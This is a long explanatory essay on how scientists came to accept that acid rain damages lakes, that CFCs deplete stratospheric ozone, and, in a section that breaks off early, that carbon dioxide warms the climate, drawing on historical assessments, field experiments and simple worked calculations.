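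Sweden's case study for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm gave a first estimate of how much of the sulphur falling on the country came from abroad. The team, led by the meteorologist Bert Bolin, predicted that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical pH within 50 years if emissions kept growing as they had been. They also estimated that sulphur pollution caused 600 to 800 deaths a year in Sweden, according to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018). The conference cited the study, but representatives of a few of Western Europe's largest emitters strongly denied that their pollution could reach Scandinavia, according to Faragó. They had some reason for caution, because the estimates were rough and came from a country that saw itself as harmed by the pollution.

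The OECD programme, which began in April 1972, was much harder to dismiss. Eleven countries took part, including Britain, and the Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) coordinated the work. By the mid-1970s, NILU records, 70 stations were collecting rain and snow for analysis and 54 were sampling the air. Each country's emissions went into a model that followed the sulphur downwind. In its simplest form, the calculation is

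*Dⱼ* = *T*₁ⱼ*E*₁ + *T*₂ⱼ*E*₂ + … + *T*ₙⱼ*E*ₙ,

where *Dⱼ* is the sulphur landing in country *j*, *E*₁ is what country 1 emits, and *T*₁ⱼ is the fraction of country 1's emissions that ends up in country *j*. The researchers worked out the fractions from winds, rainfall and chemistry, and they could check the totals against what the stations measured. They called the resulting tables "blame matrices".

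After the project's final report in 1977, scientists still disagreed about exactly how much sulphur crossed borders, but few continued to deny that it did. Arne Tollan, a participant in a 2017 symposium on the history of acid rain, said the project had ended that controversy. Its findings are the closest thing to a decisive observation that sulphur travelled between countries, but they did not show how the sulphur affected lakes.

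### The argument over Norway's fish

Norwegian lake owners had kept careful records of their catches for years, so researchers could compare fish losses with the water's chemistry. In 1972 Norway began a large research programme, known by its Norwegian initials SNSF, on how acid rain affects forests and fish.

SNSF presented its early results at an international conference in 1976. According to NILU, there was unanimous agreement that acid rain was acidifying the water and killing the fish. But Lars Walløe, who later chaired the programme's steering committee, recalled that several science professors at the University of Oslo had attacked the results and that foreign government representatives at the conference added to the criticism. The leading critic was the geologist Ivan Rosenqvist, who argued that soil produces far more acid than rain delivers. Norwegians had been abandoning hill farms,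 and as heather and forest grew back over the old pastures, acid humus built up. He thought this could explain the change in the lakes.

Rosenqvist's explanation was serious because changes in land use do alter the chemistry of lakes, and hill farming had declined over roughly the same period as emissions had risen. A correlation between acid rain and acid lakes could not rule it out. Walløe reorganised the programme and added small field experiments and computer models. In 1980 SNSF concluded that sulphur carried from a distance had acidified the lakes and rivers of southern Norway and killed many of their trout and salmon.

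British scientists and politicians did not accept the findings about fish. At a Royal Society meeting that year, Walløe recalled, a senior member said that "every important result obtained by a non-British scientist, must be confirmed."

### Reading a lake's history in its mud

Researchers needed to know what the lakes had been like before the pollution, but old measurements were a poor guide. Chemists in the 1930s had estimated pH from the colour of an indicator dye and often did not record their exact method. The National Research Council committee recalculated the change in alkalinity in New York's lakes under four sets of assumptions about those methods. Three calculations gave a typical loss of 28, 44 or 69 micromoles per litre, and the fourth gave a gain of 1.

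Lake sediment contains a better record. Diatoms are single-celled algae with glassy shells, and each species thrives within a particular range of pH. When they die, their shells sink and accumulate in the mud, layer on layer. Researchers first count the diatoms in the surface mud of many lakes and measure the water above, which tells them the pH that each species prefers. They then take a core of mud from the lake they want to study, date its layers and count the species in each one. A standard way of estimating the past pH is to average the species' preferences, weighted by how common each species is:

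estimated pH = *y*₁*u*₁ + *y*₂*u*₂ + … + *y*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *y*₁ is the share of the shells that belong to species 1 and *u*₁ is the pH that species prefers. If 60% of the shells in a layer come from species that prefer a pH of 6.5 and the rest from species that prefer 5.0, the estimate is 5.9.

The committee reviewed sediment cores from ten lakes with low alkalinity in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. Six had become increasingly acid between 1930 and 1970, and their mud also contained traces of fossil fuel burning. No known disturbance of the surrounding land could explain the change, nor could natural acidification, which usually takes centuries or millennia to lower the pH by one unit. Fish records existed for nine of the ten lakes and supported the diatom results. The committee called acid deposition, the fall of acid in both wet and dry form, "the most probable causal agent".

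Ten lakes is a small sample, and the committee found little or no acidification in the New England cores it examined. But by August 1989, according to *Effects of acidic deposition on North American lakes*, researchers had diatom histories for at least 150 lakes and had calibrated the method on about 700. They attributed the recent acidification of lakes in northern New England, Ontario and Quebec, as well as the Adirondacks, to acid deposition.

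Scottish lochs provided a good test of Rosenqvist's idea. Roger Flower and Richard Battarbee reported in 1983 that the Round Loch of Glenhead, which lies in moorland never planted with trees, had been acidifying since about 1850. At nearby Loch Grannoch, acidification had begun decades before foresters planted the surrounding land. New forests therefore could not have started the acidification at either loch.

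### Acidifying one lake and sheltering another catchment

Sediment cores can show when a lake became acidic, but only an experiment can directly test the effects of acid. In 1976 David Schindler's group began adding sulphuric acid to Lake 223, a small, remote lake in Ontario. Over eight years they lowered its pH from 6.8 to 5.0, increasing the concentration of hydrogen ions about 63 times.

The lake's food web began to fail early. *Long-term ecosystem stress*, the group's 1985 report, found that a freshwater shrimp and the fathead minnow, both important in the lake trout's food chain, had disappeared at a pH as high as 5.8. No fish species reproduced below 5.4, so the lake would have had no fish within about a decade, once the longest-lived adults died. Surveys of acid lakes had led the researchers to expect less plant growth and slower decay, but neither happened.

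The scientists also needed more acid than they had planned. Carol Kelly, one of them, told the Cary Institute that microbes in the lake were neutralising some of it. Other scientists doubted her at first, but she later found the same process in other lakes in Canada, the United States and Norway.

Researchers added the acid directly to Lake 223, so the fish failed to reproduce even though no extra aluminium had washed in from the soil. The experiment showed that acid alone could ruin a fish population, but it could not show that rain had made other lakes acid. *Recovery of fish populations in Lake 223 from experimental acidification* followed the lake for 13 years as its pH rose again. Every fish species that had survived began to reproduce successfully, and the minnow returned, but lake trout remained scarce.

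Norwegian researchers tested the link with rain by replacing acid rain with clean water. In the early 1980s, Richard Wright and his colleagues built a transparent roof over a catchment of 860 square metres at Risdalsheia in southern Norway. They caught the acid rain on the roof and watered the ground underneath with clean water and a little sea salt. A second roofed catchment received the local acid rain, to separate the effect of the clean water from the effect of the roof. Within a few years the clean-water catchment was releasing roughly half as much sulphate. The acidity of its runoff fell by less, because natural organic acids made up part of the difference. At Sogndal, where the rain was fairly clean, the researchers added acid, and the runoff became more acidic.

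These experiments were a more direct answer to Rosenqvist than any survey could be, because only the rain had changed, while the soil and plants under the roof were the same as before.

### The American reviews

American experts reached similar conclusions about some lakes well before 1990, but disagreed over how many lakes were affected and what to do. In *Atmosphere-Biosphere Interactions* (1981), a National Research Council committee judged the circumstantial evidence against power stations overwhelming and recommended large cuts in acid deposition. Schindler chaired the committee, and Gorham and Odén were members. Unlike the Surgeon General's panel on smoking, it included several of the scientists who had raised the alarm, which gave it more expertise but made it easier for opponents to dismiss. That year the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described acid rain as possibly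 one of the most polarising and least understood energy and environment issues of the decade.

The United States and Canada set up joint scientific groups to prepare for a treaty. *Acid Deposition*, an account by Riordan, an American participant, reports that both sides agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred lakes in the United States and about 100 in Canada. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these to thousands of unstudied lakes. The Americans refused because researchers had concentrated on known trouble spots and because soils and rocks can differ greatly within a region.

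The two sides also disagreed about a safe limit. The Canadians had seen no acid lakes where rain and snow brought less than 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year, and proposed that figure as a target. The Americans pointed out that some Scandinavian lakes were acid at only 10 kilograms. This was a reasonable scientific objection, but it also suited an administration that opposed controls. The administration's supporters estimated that controls could cost $4 billion a year. The talks broke down in 1982.

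The White House commissioned a review that year from a panel chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, who also led a 1983 report on climate. The panel's interim statement in 1983 recommended starting to cut emissions even though nobody could yet quantify the damage. Its full report came out in 1984. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that White House staff sent Nierenberg changes that made the summary less urgent, and that other panel members had not approved them. The dispute was mainly about how strongly the summary supported action, not whether sulphur emissions produced acid rain.

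The National Research Council's 1986 committee was more systematic, naming three kinds of evidence for a cause: a relationship that holds consistently across different data, a step-by-step mechanism, and a response when someone changes the suspected cause. It wanted at least two, and relied mainly on consistency and mechanism. On that basis it concluded that sulphate from the air had made some Adirondack lakes less alkaline, though it could not say how many.

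This conclusion meets the rule for an attribution finding, which is a good reason to date acceptance to 1986 instead of 1990. But the committee's firmest evidence concerned a handful of lakes in one mountain range. The working date is 1990, when large assessments in both North America and Europe reported their findings.

### What the 1990 assessments found

Congress had created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to study the question for ten years. Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. Supporters of emission controls suspected that the program was a delaying tactic, and accepted the research only if it addressed gaps that mattered to policy. An interim report in 1987 deepened their suspicion, because its executive summary differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters.

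The research did fill the gap that had divided the American and Canadian scientists. NAPAP took a statistical sample of lakes in the regions most likely to contain sensitive waters, instead of choosing lakes with known problems. In early results reported in GAO's *Acid Rain*, about 1 in 25 lakes in the upper Midwest and 1 in 5 in Florida were acidic. Some lakes are naturally acidic, so NAPAP also had to work out where the acid came from. It estimated that about 1,180 of the lakes covered by its survey were acidic, and that deposition from the air was the main source of acid in about three-quarters of them. Natural organic acids were the main source in most of the others.

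These results supported the claim about lakes but made the problem look smaller than many people had feared. About 4% of the surveyed lakes were acidic, not counting those that had lost alkalinity without yet turning acidic or that turned acidic only briefly when snow melted. J. Laurence Kulp, a former NAPAP research director, took a sceptical view of the damage in a 1990 paper for the Cato Institute, but he still identified sulphur dioxide from large coal-burning power stations as the main target for reducing acid rain.

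Britain's confirmation came from the Surface Waters Acidification Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. The national science academies of Britain, Norway and Sweden organised it, and the British electricity and coal industries paid for it. Its scientists combined diatom histories with studies of soils, streams and fish, and tested changes in land use as a rival explanation. They concluded that acid deposition was the main cause of recent acidification in the affected lakes. Their findings were more credible because the industries funding the work had an interest in a different answer. According to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, the programme added many details but left SNSF's main conclusions unchanged.

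It took several kinds of evidence to settle the claim that acid rain damages lakes. The sediment cores came closest to settling it alone, because they recorded the lakes' past acidity and showed lakes turning acid where changes in land use could not explain it. In experiments, adding acid to Lake 223 harmed its fish, and keeping acid rain out with the roof at Risdalsheia began to reverse the chemical changes.

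### How the forest claim shrank

By then, the claim about forests had become the most famous part of the warning. In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, who had studied the Solling forest for years, warned that sulphur was releasing aluminium in the soil and seriously threatening Europe's forests. Newspapers printed photographs of dead trees from the "Black Triangle", the border region of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated". But fear of losing the forests did more than the evidence from lakes to bring West Germany and other countries into the 1985 agreement to cut sulphur emissions, five years before the large assessments were published.

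Some of the damage was real. Sulphur dioxide gas kills plants at high concentrations, and near the smelter at Wawa, Gorham had found only two plant species where an unpolluted forest would have had 20 to 40. But damage close to a smelter or a cluster of dirty power stations is poor evidence that dilute acid rain was killing forests hundreds of kilometres away. SNSF had looked for an effect on tree growth in Norway and found none.

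In North America, the strongest evidence that acid rain damaged forests came from red spruce high in the Appalachians. Since the early 1960s, their growth rings had narrowed and more of them had been dying. In 1986, the National Research Council could not separate the effects of acid deposition from those of unusual weather, competition between trees and other stresses. By 1990, NAPAP had found no general decline of American forests from acid rain, but it concluded that acid cloud water was probably making the high-altitude spruce less able to survive cold winters.

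Later research partly supported Ulrich's claim, but found slower damage than he had warned of. Driscoll and Fakharaei report that acid deposition has depleted forest soils of available calcium, which trees need and which rock replaces only slowly. Ulrich was right that acid rain was changing the soil, though most of the forests he feared for did not die.

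## How did ozone depletion by CFCs become accepted?

In the 1960s chemists could explain how sunlight makes ozone, but the stratosphere held less of it than their theory predicted, so something had to be removing it. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen showed that natural nitrogen oxides could be responsible. A year later Harold Johnston, in California, argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of planned supersonic airliners could destroy even more ozone. Both papers relied on catalysis, in which a trace of one gas can control a much larger amount of another. Cicerone treats this idea as central to the subject in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

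The English scientist James Lovelock invented a detector that could find CFCs at a few parts per trillion. He measured them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. By then the lower atmosphere held about 100 parts per trillion of one common CFC and 60 of another. This was roughly all that industry had ever made, so apparently nothing was removing them.

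Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, tried to work out where CFCs would eventually go. Rain does not wash them out, because they barely dissolve in water. They do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere or react with the molecules that break down many other pollutants. Rowland and Molina could find only one important way for CFCs to leave the lower atmosphere, which was to rise. Above about 20 kilometres, CFCs are exposed to ultraviolet light that ozone and oxygen filter out lower down, and this light splits off their chlorine. Rowland and Molina calculated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years, and that if industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time.

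### Why one chlorine atom destroys so much ozone

Ultraviolet light makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen, and a slow reaction turns it back:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

Chlorine provides a faster route to the same result:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and O₂. The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom to form another O₂ molecule, releasing the chlorine atom, which can react with more ozone. Together, the two reactions give O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂.

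The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, often methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not attack ozone. Molina and Rowland's figures give a rough idea of how long that takes. Chlorine reacts with methane about a thousandth as readily as with ozone, and the stratosphere can contain ten times as much ozone as methane. The chance that a chlorine atom meets its end in methane on any one round is then

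*p* ≈ 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

so on average it reacts with about 1/*p*, or 10,000, ozone molecules first. The real number varies with altitude, and nitrogen oxides can interrupt the cycle too. But hydrogen chloride isn't a permanent end either, because hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of water, can release the chlorine again. It leaves for good only when the hydrogen chloride drifts down into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Cicerone points out that with a chain of 10,000 rounds, a gas present in parts per billion can control ozone, which is present at about 10 parts per million.

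Richard Stolarski and Cicerone had described the same chlorine cycle in 1973. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a large and growing source of chlorine. An earlier estimate was that nitric oxide from high-flying aircraft would cut ozone by 6%. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFC emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as there were nitric oxide molecules in that estimate. Their paper gave no percentage for ozone loss from CFCs, and later accounts disagree about the loss they predicted. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives 7 to 13% over a century, while the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20 to 30%.

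Molina and Rowland also admitted that their calculations covered only reactions between gases. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on solid or liquid particles in the stratosphere. For the next decade, modelers left those reactions out.

### The Academy's changing estimates

The National Academy of Sciences reported on CFCs a little over two years after Molina and Rowland's paper. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes two studies released on 13 September 1976, one on the chemistry and one on the environmental effects. The Academy accepted that CFCs would deplete ozone and put the eventual loss at 7.5%. This was the first assessed consensus. Three years later another Academy panel more than doubled the estimate to 16.5%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the panel expected half of this loss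 within 30 years. A British government report, by contrast, said such numbers had little meaning when scientists understood so little about ozone depletion.

The estimates then fell. Cicerone put the figure at perhaps 6% in the Academy's 1982 report, and NASA's *Present State of Knowledge of the Upper Atmosphere* (1984) gave 3.3 to 5.5%. By 1984 most scientists accepted 2 to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times.

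| Year | Estimated eventual loss of total ozone | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | National Academy of Sciences |
| 1979 | 16.5% | National Academy of Sciences |
| 1982 | About 6% | Cicerone, for the Academy |
| 1984 | 3.3 to 5.5% | NASA |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Widely accepted figure |
| 1986 | 4.9 to 9.4% | Draft NASA report |

Most of these swings came from laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run, and many involved hydroxyl. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so a model with more hydroxyl predicts more ozone loss. In 1977 chemists found that a reaction producing hydroxyl was much faster than they had thought, and the estimates rose. Between 1979 and 1981 they found that several reactions removing it were also faster, and the estimates fell. With these corrections, the calculated amount of chlorine monoxide below 30 kilometres matched balloon measurements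 more closely, but Cicerone still expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

### Why a falling estimate did not mean a falling hazard

The 1984 figures were reassuring only about the total amount of ozone. NASA's models still predicted that about half the ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres would disappear. The predicted total changed little because the models also predicted small percentage gains lower down, where most of the ozone is. Losing ozone high up lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where it can make new ozone.

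A small difference between a large loss and a large gain is very sensitive to errors in either. In one scenario that Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory calculated, a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain below it produced a net loss of only 2%. If *s* is the share of ozone in the upper region, then

−0.30*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = −0.02,

which gives *s* = 0.3. Now suppose the gain in the lower region is 5% instead of 10%. The net loss becomes 0.30 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.7, or 5.5%, nearly three times as much. The lower stratosphere was also where the chemistry was least certain.

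The estimates also assumed that industry would keep releasing CFCs at a constant rate. The draft NASA report used the 1980 rate, a choice Wuebbles called "silly" because production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that ozone would fall by 26% by 2075 if production grew by 2.5% a year. Many scientists thought the agency's projections were too high, but Wuebbles's calculations also showed larger losses when production grew.

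Even a small loss of ozone could do a lot of harm. The Academy had estimated in 1982 that each 1% drop would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. At that rate, a 2% loss would cause at least 24,000 a year.

It was still reasonable to be less worried in 1984 than in 1979. When NASA's scientists included rising methane, carbon dioxide and aircraft exhaust, most of their calculations showed total ozone increasing for a few decades. Ground stations had found no significant global trend during the 1970s (+0.4% ± 1.4%). The only hint of a loss was a decline of about 0.3% a year at around 40 kilometres, where the theory predicted the largest effect. But the scientists warned that the range of 3.3 to 5.5% measured only how closely the models agreed, and that the true uncertainty was larger. All the models left out the same reactions, so comparing them could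 not reveal the omission.

Governments had little reason to hurry. In March 1985, delegates from 43 countries met in Vienna to discuss international controls on CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same, but the delegates agreed only to study the problem and meet again in 1987.

### The hole over Halley

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. They measured it in Dobson units. One hundred units is enough ozone to form a pure layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure, and the world average is about 300. Halley's October average fell from around 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three, at first thought the decline might be a local peculiarity, according to UKRI's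 *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, criticised the way assessments had used models of a single column of air at 30° north. People had treated the results as global by default. As the title suggests, they already suspected chlorine, but their evidence was indirect. CFC concentrations had risen while ozone fell, but many other things could have changed over the same years.

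NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since late 1978. NASA's software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. Scientists were still checking these readings when the British paper came out. Donald Heath, who was responsible for one of the satellite's instruments, told the Los Angeles Times that his team had suspected a fault in it because the values were so low. The British measurements convinced them that the data were right. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argues that a result is much more powerful when several independent records show it. The satellite record also showed that the hole was at least as large as Antarctica, which measurements from Halley alone could not show.

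The ozone hole was also getting deeper. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, reports that the average October ozone measured by satellite in a band around 80° south fell from 319 Dobson units in 1979 to 157 in 1987. At altitudes of 15 to 20 kilometres, more than 95% of the ozone disappeared between August and October 1987.

No model had predicted anything like the ozone hole. Most calculations suggested that CFCs should by then have removed about half a percent of the world's ozone, too little to detect. "The chemistry's not there," Rowland said of the models in 1986. The hole supported his warning and made the danger look much greater, but his theory as it stood could not explain it.

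### Sun, wind or chlorine?

Scientists soon proposed three explanations. One was that an active Sun produces extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which could sink over the pole during the winter and destroy ozone in spring. This was plausible because researchers had watched bursts of solar particles reduce ozone at high latitudes in 1972. But solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, so the loss should have eased as activity declined in the mid-1980s.

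Others thought a change in air circulation had caused the hole. Air normally sinks over Antarctica in spring and brings ozone down with it. If the circulation had reversed, air from near the ground, which contains little ozone, would rise into the lower stratosphere, and ozone levels there could fall without any ozone being destroyed. The Antarctic stratosphere had been getting colder in October and November since 1979, which supported this idea. However, temperatures in August and September had hardly changed, and most of the ozone disappeared in September. Ozone also warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so the hole itself probably caused some of the cooling in October and November.

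Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, a 1986 paper whose authors included Rowland and Wuebbles, proposed that chlorine reacted on the surfaces of ice clouds. In most of the stratosphere, nearly all the chlorine from CFCs is locked up in two fairly harmless gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice form, and on them these gases can react together:

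ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃.

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, and when the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms.

The 1974 cycle would still have been too slow, because it needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described another cycle that does not need them:

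2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

Overall, this cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules. It requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to collide, so doubling the concentration of chlorine monoxide makes the cycle run about four times as fast.

Laboratory work made the ice reactions more believable. Earlier experiments on related reactions had suggested that fewer than one collision in a thousand would cause a reaction. In 1987 Mario Molina and his colleagues found that at least one collision in twenty did on ice containing hydrogen chloride. At that rate, the clouds could convert the chlorine within hours or days.

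There was still the question of why ozone had fallen by half when chlorine had only doubled. One possible answer involved nitrogen dioxide, which normally ends the destruction by turning chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. Each time the freed chlorine goes back into chlorine nitrate and reacts on the ice again, the process uses up one molecule of hydrogen chloride and two of nitrogen dioxide. If there is more than half as much hydrogen chloride as nitrogen oxides, in symbols

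[HCl] > 0.5 [NOₓ],

the nitrogen oxides run out first and the chlorine stays active. A gradual rise in chlorine could then have crossed this threshold in the 1970s and produced a sudden loss. It was a plausible idea, but nobody had yet modelled the whole twenty-year record with it.

### The 1987 flights

The three explanations predicted different mixtures of gases inside the hole. Susan Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986, where scientists found little hydrogen chloride and a lot of active chlorine in the air overhead, which favoured the ice-cloud theory. But they measured from a single place on the ground, so they could not map fine changes in chlorine and ozone across the hole's edge.

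In August and September 1987 NASA and its partners flew two aircraft over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. The ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, could sample air at 18.5 kilometres, inside the layer that was losing ozone. A DC-8 flew lower and measured the gases overhead.

| | Nitrogen oxides | Long-lived gases from near the ground | Chlorine monoxide |
|---|---|---|---|
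| Solar activity | High | No clear prediction | No rise needed |
| Rising air | No clear prediction | Increase as ozone falls | No rise needed |
| Chlorine on ice clouds | Low | No increase needed | High where ozone is being lost |
| Aircraft measurements | Low | Nearly constant during September | Over 100 times the level at middle latitudes |

The solar theory failed because nitrogen compounds totaled only 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the disturbed region, compared with 8 to 12 outside it. The rising-air theory failed because gases such as nitrous oxide, which come from near the ground, stayed fairly steady through September while ozone fell sharply.

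The best evidence for chlorine came from repeated flights across the edge of the disturbed region. In August, air with more chlorine monoxide also tended to have more ozone. By mid-September the pattern had reversed. Ozone readings dropped when the ER-2 flew into air with high chlorine monoxide, and one often rose as the other fell even over short distances. The ozone had disappeared after the sunlight returned. If chlorine-rich air had simply arrived with little ozone, the August flights should have shown the same pattern as the September ones. The rate of ozone loss at the ER-2's highest altitudes also matched the rate that the measured chlorine monoxide should have caused, assuming chemists understood the new cycle correctly.

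Hartmann and colleagues still had open questions. They could not explain why chlorine monoxide fell off steeply at lower altitudes, where ozone was also declining, and chemists had not yet measured some of the key reaction rates well. Weather was also essential, because strong winds around the pole kept the air inside cold and isolated long enough for chemical reactions to destroy the ozone. Supporters of the air-movement theory were therefore right that the hole depended on the circulation, even though a change in the circulation did not explain the loss.

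The flights were arguably more decisive than the discovery of the hole. The 1985 paper convinced scientists that something serious was happening, but they could still reasonably disagree about the cause. After the flights, both rival theories had failed crucial tests.

### The treaty came before the finding

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the research flights had finished. Developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. No assessment body had yet attributed any ozone loss to CFCs. Negotiators could draw on a theory that assessments had supported since 1976, forecasts of rising production, and observations of an alarming ozone hole that nobody had fully explained. It is hard to say how much the hole influenced them, but the treaty cannot have depended on the results of the flights.

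The attribution finding followed in March 1988. NASA had organised the international Ozone Trends Panel, which included Rowland, to recheck the measurements from satellites and ground stations. Hartmann and his colleagues wrote the panel's chapter on Antarctica and concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that chlorine chemistry contributes to the hole.

The panel also found the first statistically significant decline in ozone outside Antarctica. It corrected the ground records and accounted for the seasons, the 11-year solar cycle and a natural cycle of about 28 months in tropical winds. It then found that winter ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 2.3 to 6.2% from 1969 to 1986, with larger losses further north. These latitudes include most of Europe and the United States, so the problem no longer seemed confined to a nearly uninhabited region.

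DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. It had supported some international limits since 1986, but in early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Trends Panel announced its results on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would phase out production. The timing suggests the panel's findings changed the company's position. DuPont was also developing substitutes, and the treaty was already likely to create a market for them, so giving up CFCs cost it less than it would have a decade earlier.

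The next year, an international assessment by scientists from 25 countries used firmer language. *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), published by the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme and several governments, concluded that man-made chlorine and bromine were "primarily responsible" for the Antarctic loss. The scientists calculated that the measured amounts of both explained 60 to 100% of the rapid decline in September 1987. If "contributes" is too weak for an attribution finding, the finding dates to 1989, only a year later.

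The assessment drew weaker conclusions about the rest of the world. Known natural processes could not explain the northern decline, but the models still did not properly include chemistry on ice clouds, so nobody could say how much of the decline was due to CFCs. In early 1989, scientists had found the same disturbed chlorine chemistry over the Arctic, but no clear evidence of ozone loss. The Arctic stratosphere usually warms before the Sun returns, so its ice clouds disappear too early for chlorine to destroy as much ozone as it does over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol required regular scientific reviews, and the 1989 report supplied the evidence for the first. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

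## How did human-caused greenhouse warming become accepted?

Scientists agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth years before they could detect the warming, just as they had accepted the chemistry of CFCs before anyone measured ozone loss. Before they agreed, they had to give up two objections that most of them had considered decisive.

The basic physics dates from the 1850s. Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, put a glass tube of carbon dioxide in the sun and found that the gas absorbed heat. She speculated that an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide would have made the planet warmer. Scientists ignored her brief note, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). In 1859 John Tyndall showed that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation, which is how the ground gives off heat.

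When Arrhenius studied the ice ages, he focused on carbon dioxide because volcanoes set its level over geological time, whereas water vapour changes from day to day. A little warming from carbon dioxide would put more water vapour in the air, which would trap more heat. In an 1896 paper, he calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 5 to 6°C of warming.

### Two reasons to dismiss the idea

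A few years later the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström had an assistant shine infrared radiation through a tube containing somewhat less carbon dioxide than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, hardly any more radiation got through. This suggested that carbon dioxide was already absorbing all the radiation it could, and that adding more would make no difference. Water vapour, which is far more abundant, also appeared to absorb the same wavelengths.

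The experiment was slightly inaccurate, but the main mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. Air absorbs heat from below and sends some of it upward again, layer by layer, and the heat escapes to space only from a height where little absorbing gas remains above. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. The air there is colder, so it radiates less, and the Earth loses less heat than it receives from the Sun until everything below has warmed. As a rough modern figure, doubling carbon dioxide raises the average height of escape by 150 metres. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so the surface has to warm by

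0.15 km × 6.5°C per km ≈ 1°C

to restore the balance, before any extra water vapour adds to it. This works even if the air near the ground blocks every ray. Water vapour can't prevent it, because there is very little of it in the cold upper air.

Arrhenius set out much of this argument in a long reply, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming, but he published in a physics journal that few meteorologists read. The American Meteorological Society's 1951 handbook still described the theory as abandoned because of water vapour. Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, judges that scientists learned almost nothing of value about the subject for half a century after 1896. This slightly undervalues the work of Hulburt and Callendar,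 though neither persuaded many scientists.

The other objection was that the oceans would absorb whatever carbon dioxide industry emitted. Most scientists expected this because seawater contains about fifty times as much carbon as the air. Callendar replied that only a thin surface layer touches the air, and that the rest would take thousands of years to circulate. Nobody knew how fast the oceans turned over, so his critics could reasonably assume that they did so fast enough to absorb the emissions. They also doubted his evidence that carbon dioxide had risen at all, since old measurements varied with the wind and with nearby factories, forests and flocks of sheep.

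### What removed the water-vapour objection

After the Second World War, the American military paid for much better measurements of infrared absorption, mainly for weapons engineers. At the low pressures of the upper atmosphere, the broad bands in the old measurements turned out to be clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and the lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly did not overlap. In 1952 Lewis Kaplan used an early digital computer to show that more carbon dioxide must change the balance of radiation high in the atmosphere.

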